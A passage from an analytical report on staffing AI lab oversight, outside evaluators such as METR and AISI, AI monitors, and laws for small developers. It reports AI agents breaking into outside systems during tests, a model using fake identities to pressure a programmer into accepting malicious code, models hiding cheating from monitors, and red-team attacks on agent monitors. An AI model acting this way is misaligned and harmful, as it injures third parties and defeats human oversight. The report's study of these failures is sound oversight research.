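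The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because the small companies in Doyle, Ge and McVay's data were often short of money, while Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop have raised billions of dollars between them. They could pay for 34 overseers, so if they had too few, the reason would be their priorities or the difficulty of recruiting. Schuett doubted that any candidate would have all the qualities he wanted in an auditor, including knowledge of both AI and auditing.

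Fraud statistics support the same conclusion, though less firmly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2018 *Report to the Nations* gave a median loss of $200,000 per case at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $104,000 at larger ones. Later editions found a smaller gap. The figures cover only cases that professional examiners investigated, so they may overstate small businesses' typical losses if those businesses hire examiners only after losing a lot. Even so, an equal loss would be a much larger share of a small company's income.

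Nuclear regulators set minimum staffing levels. US rules require at least four licensed operators on each shift at a site with one operating reactor, two of them senior. Two operating reactors that share a control room need five. At about five people per post, one reactor needs about 20 licensed operators and two need about 25. The minimum depends on the number of reactors and control rooms, not on the size of the power company.

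The minimum number of people can fall if the machine becomes easier to control. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator accepted NuScale's plan to run up to 12 small reactors with a crew of three, after NuScale had tested crews on a simulator. A small AI lab could make a similar case for a less autonomous model, but it would need equally good evidence.

### What it takes to protect the weights

Thieves decide how much effort to put into stealing a model based on its value, regardless of the size of the lab that built it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

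| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | What the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Standard industry security, done thoroughly |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Weights on few systems, few staff with access, and a programme to detect insiders |
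| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Strict isolation, and weights that stay encrypted while in use |
| 5 | Leading state hackers on a top priority | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, special hardware and probably help from national security agencies |

At level 5, the attackers would outnumber a 30-person lab by 33 to one and DeepSeek's staff of early 2025 by at least five to one. Only the largest labs could employ about as many people, and even they would probably need a government's help.

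Small labs have an advantage against insider theft, because each additional person with access to the model weights raises the risk of employing a thief, as each additional guard does at a nuclear site. But if only six people have access, one of them may also have to monitor the access logs, so the person responsible for noticing a theft could be the thief.

### How many people labs assign to safety

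Labs publish almost nothing that shows how close they come to these numbers. In its survey for the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". Z.ai had fewer than 1,000 staff in mid-2025, so this is at least 1% of them. The team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round the model's safeguards, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people do longer-term research.

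OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of work and Meta named two teams, but none said how many people did the work. Such lists can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's list included its preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts it as the third safety team the company has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness, though OpenAI denies having disbanded the preparedness team.

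Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI had well over 1,000 employees, so those 16 were less than 2% of its staff. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the company had over 1,000 staff.

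Job advertisements are public, but they are a poor substitute for staff numbers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28% respectively. They also counted 21 chip design jobs at OpenAI, about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 open jobs there, including about 50 in research and 200 in sales. They did not count safety jobs separately. One advertisement may also lead to ten hires or none, and open jobs show where a company wants to grow, not where its staff are now.

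These counts can't be compared directly with the 34 people in the worked example, because a team that studies how models might deceive people may never test a particular release, and a security engineer may not appear in any count of safety staff. Labs could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing how many full-time people do each of the seven jobs and whom they report to. These figures would reveal little to competitors and would show whether a lab had anyone on duty at night.

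When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their emergency plans, Z.ai ticked every option, including a named commander, a 24-hour duty roster and a full drill in the past year. OpenAI described response leads and on-call rotations, and Anthropic referred to its policies. If Z.ai's roster drew on a safety team of ten, keeping one person awake at all times would take half the team. The company may rotate staff from other teams or let people sleep on call, but its answer leaves this unclear.

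### The case for a small lab

A small lab may need fewer people than the worked example assumes. It has fewer products, and a lab that has released nothing has no customers to monitor. Fewer people train fewer models, so there are fewer tests to run. Staff also spend less time coordinating, and an engineer with a doubt can raise it directly with the person who decides. Before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' warning never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision.

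Extra layers of oversight can also do harm. Schuett lists the common criticisms of the three-lines model. Risk staff may adopt the attitudes of the people they supervise, or see only what those people choose to show them. The layers are expensive, and they may create false confidence, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The best evidence he found concerned internal audit alone. It included a survey of 37 German companies in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though perceived risk may fall without any change in the real risk.

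These points justify a smaller monitoring team and a simpler structure, but they are a much weaker argument for cutting the fixed jobs. A lab without customers still has weights that somebody could steal, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. The amount of internal monitoring a lab needs depends on how many agents it runs, so staff numbers would be a bad guide for Discovery Loop, whose 43 people say they already run experiments on the scale of much larger organisations.

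Short lines of communication also help only if the person who hears a concern is willing to stop. In a lab of 30, the founder may be the head of research, the risk officer and the person whose wealth depends most on the release. An engineer can reach the founder in a minute, but nobody can overrule them. Appointing one person with the power to refuse, who reports to a board the founder doesn't control, would take about 3% of the lab's staff. That is probably the best use of a small lab's first oversight post, although one person can't also test the model, guard the weights and monitor the agents.

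A small lab whose models are well behind the frontier adds less new risk than one that makes a capability jump, so it could reasonably start with the lean version. But a jump could take the lab from an ordinary model to a dangerous one within a single training run, while hiring and training 20 more overseers might take a year. A lab trying to make a jump would therefore have to recruit them before it knows whether it needs them.

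## Can outside evaluators, AI reviewers or the law make up for a small staff?

A small lab that can't hire enough overseers in time may be able to get help. Nonprofit evaluators, government testers, AI models and security companies can each do part of the work, and the law can require some of it.

| Substitute | Jobs it can do | Main cost to the lab | Independent of the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Capability and alignment tests, parts of an audit | Staff time, sharing secrets | Partly, because the lab controls access |
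| Government testers | Capability tests | Staff time, sharing secrets | Mostly |
| AI reviewers | Monitoring, code review | Computing | No, if the lab runs them |
| Cloud and security companies | Physical security, alerts at night | Fees | Mostly, but some are also investors or competitors |

None of them can replace the risk officer, because somebody with authority inside the lab still has to be willing to refuse a release.

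### How METR reviewed Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented outside checks on an AI lab. In the lightest kind, reviewers read the company's own risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

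Such reviews can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on an internal survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about the level of risk. METR saw some of the private evidence behind the report but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

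METR has also tested labs' defences by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and found new weaknesses there. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

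The assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up went deeper. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that their access included test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and researchers who could explain the numbers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

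This access let METR see that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. The public version said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Only the private version gave the central estimate, which was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

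Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also have to take much of METR's work on trust. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them. Revealing secrets to competitors harms a lab, and the harm would be greater for a small lab whose main asset is one secret method.

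### Is METR independent enough?

METR did not build the models it reviews, but its independence from the labs that did is in doubt. It accepts no money from AI companies and is funded by donations, but it uses large amounts of free computing from them and needs their permission for access. Midway through the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR recognised it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

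Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges notes that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

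Gyges is right about authority, but a review without authority can still reveal a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff found those records in August while collecting material for METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before METR had examined anything.

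In October Anthropic gave METR more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings.

### Could a small lab get the same review?

METR has published no reviews of small labs. The company reviews on its list since October 2025 all concern Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that agents inside a lab escape its control. METR has been able to test some of DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. Those tests can show what a model can do, but not whether DeepSeek secures its systems or monitors its agents.

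The shortage of people is a serious obstacle. METR lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. Placing six people in each of the five labs with the most compute would take 30. If the 25 spent half their working time on assessments like the one at Anthropic, they could complete about 21 a year:

(25 people × 46 weeks × ½) / 27 weeks ≈ 21

That leaves some room for small labs, especially for three-week exercises, but METR has good reason to focus on the labs with the most capable models. Money is less of a constraint, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

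METR doesn't charge the companies it reviews, so a small lab would mainly give up time and secrecy. If METR held as many interviews at Discovery Loop as it did at Anthropic, they would take up a third of the staff. The lab would also depend on the evaluator's security. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models (METR, 2026). They later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security, but it faces the same fixed security costs as a small lab.

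Outside testers can also cause accidents. All four Claude incidents happened in tests that the same partner company had built. The company's setup was supposed to cut Claude off from the internet but connected it by mistake.

Even an evaluator with enough staff and full access could not certify that a lab is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests only because it learned to pass them in training. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, an outside review is useful mainly for finding specific faults, and a small lab shouldn't treat a review that finds none as permission to release.

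### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with over 100 technical staff, far more than METR. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5 show what such a body can find. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it created fake identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

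The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 under an earlier name. In 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models, which it could download without the company's help. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so it had an interest in the result. But other researchers can repeat the tests because the models are public.

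Government testers can examine a small lab's model after the lab publishes it. Before release, they mostly rely on invitations, and they have focused on the leading companies. They are independent of the labs but not entirely of other evaluators, since AISI donates to METR.

### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers are the easiest substitute for a small lab to get, and they suit the fastest-growing job, which is reviewing records. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 staff for a year.

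The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, because a reviewer that catches only half of all incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four if each detection were independent. But the four had the same cause, so a reviewer that recognised one would probably recognise the rest, and it could still have missed an incident of a different kind.

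Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that, in controlled tests, a model acting as a monitor caught 95% of another model's cheating on programming tasks when it could read that model's written reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. They also found that when they used the monitor's verdicts in training, the other model could learn to keep cheating while hiding its intentions. A lab that relies on this kind of monitoring therefore has to avoid training on the monitor's verdicts.

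*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on agents that secretly pursued a harmful second task while doing an ordinary one. The best monitor ranked a harmful record above an innocent one 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87). That would be good for judging a single suspicious record but poor for a lab sorting through thousands of innocent ones.

As an invented example, suppose a lab's agents produce 100,000 records a week, ten of which show real misbehaviour, and the monitor catches nine of them. The number of people the lab needs to check the monitor's alerts depends almost entirely on how many are false alarms.

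| Share of innocent records flagged | Alerts a week | Real cases among them | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 3 hours |

The lab needs four full-time readers at a rate of 1%, and more than 99% of what they read is harmless. At 0.01%, one person could do the job in a morning.

In code review, false alarms seem to be less of a problem. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that after it introduced an AI reviewer, the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong. Those figures don't show how many bugs it missed. Anthropic put the average price of a review at $15 to $25, so 50 reviews a day would cost a small lab about $250,000 over 250 working days, probably less than one experienced engineer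 would.

### Why a copy of the model makes a poor second opinion

A copy of a model used to review its work tends to miss the same problems as the original. If training has led the model to treat a shortcut as acceptable, the copy will probably accept it too, however many times the lab runs the review.

Choosing an AI reviewer from another company helps, but less than one might expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different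 companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

In METR's (2026) experiments, detection also depended on how strong the monitor was compared with the agent it watched. A small lab that makes a capability jump would have no stronger model to use as a monitor. It could use its own new model, which shares the agent's blind spots, or buy a weaker one, which may fail to interpret the agent's actions. Simple software rules are a useful addition because they don't depend on a model's judgement. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a test contacts an outside address would have caught the connection error in the Claude incidents.

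Labs already use their own models as reviewers. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section with Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but the company chooses the reviewer's training, instructions and access, so the review can't count as an independent check.

### Services that labs can share

Pooling works best for jobs that need the same number of people whatever the lab's size. Filling one security post around the clock takes about five people, so if ten labs paid a security company to watch all their systems from one desk, each would pay for half a person. The company could notice a login from an unexpected country or somebody copying large files at night, but it could not easily judge whether an AI agent was doing something it should not, because that depends on what the lab had asked the agent to do.

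Cloud providers guard the buildings and maintain the machines, and some offer chips that keep data encrypted during use, which is one of RAND's requirements for resisting state hackers. The customer still decides who can log in and which databases are open, so renting from a cloud provider would not by itself prevent a mistake like DeepSeek's. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models and own shares in other AI developers. If Alphabet guarded the weights of Discovery Loop or Safe Superintelligence, it would have an investor's interest in their releases.

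Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Anyone can read the forum's published guidance, but members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety, so a small lab would normally qualify for the private warnings only after it had built a leading model. The forum can spread good practice, but it can't independently check its members because they fund and run it.

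### What the law requires of developers of different sizes

Three sets of rules have explicit thresholds for the compute used to train a model, and two of them also depend on revenue.

| Law | Threshold for safety duties | Allowance for smaller developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Lighter duties if revenue is $500 million or less | In force since January 2026 |
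| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Uses the same $500 million line | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Simpler ways to comply, but no exemption | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting companies under common control, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Only these larger developers face the act's penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

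The RAISE Act, as passed by the New York legislature in 2025, covered developers that had used more than $100 million of compute on frontier models. Before signing it, the governor agreed with the legislature to replace this test with California's revenue threshold. The change matters most for well-funded labs with nothing to sell. At the price DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million, which Safe Superintelligence could easily afford. The original bill would have covered the company after such a run, but under the revenue threshold the company would not face the heavier duties.

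Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, outside evaluators should test the most powerful models, unless a similar model is already known to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help with this and have simpler ways to comply, but a lab of 30 people with a model that powerful still has to assess the same dangers as a large lab.

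The EU defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either sales of no more than €50 million or assets of no more than €43 million. A lab with 43 employees, a billion dollars in the bank and no sales could still qualify, unless a large company owned a quarter of it or more.

The US has no comparable federal law for frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement still works like licensing, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Anthropic notes that companies have also signed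 a White House accord committing them to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't itself supply them.

### Should small developers be exempt?

The main argument for exempting small developers is that oversight has fixed costs. If the 34 overseers in the earlier example cost $500,000 each, a lab would spend $17 million a year on them. That is more than half the revenue of a $30 million company, but 0.1% of the revenue of a $17 billion one. Heavy rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, including from labs that might find safer methods. Most small developers also build models well behind the frontier, where they add little new danger.

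The argument against is that a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its developer's revenue. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability to pay when a developer's money comes from investors. The same $17 million would be 1.4% of what Discovery Loop raised in its first round and about 0.2% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised in total.

Compute thresholds avoid that problem but can miss capable models. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, with less than a third of the compute in the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the compute in the American ones. The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling. At the rate Patel and Han measured, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP one year would need only about half as much the next, which would put it below the American thresholds. The EU can deal with this case by case, because the Commission may also designate a model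 below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The fixed-cost argument applies most strongly to paperwork, such as long public frameworks and regular summaries, and less to testing a model that may be dangerous, reporting an incident, or protecting an employee who objects. Legislators could scale the paperwork to a developer's revenue and tie testing to a model's measured capability, with a public body paying for the tests if the developer can't. Evaluators would then need time for small labs, but METR's 25 technical staff are not enough even for the large ones.
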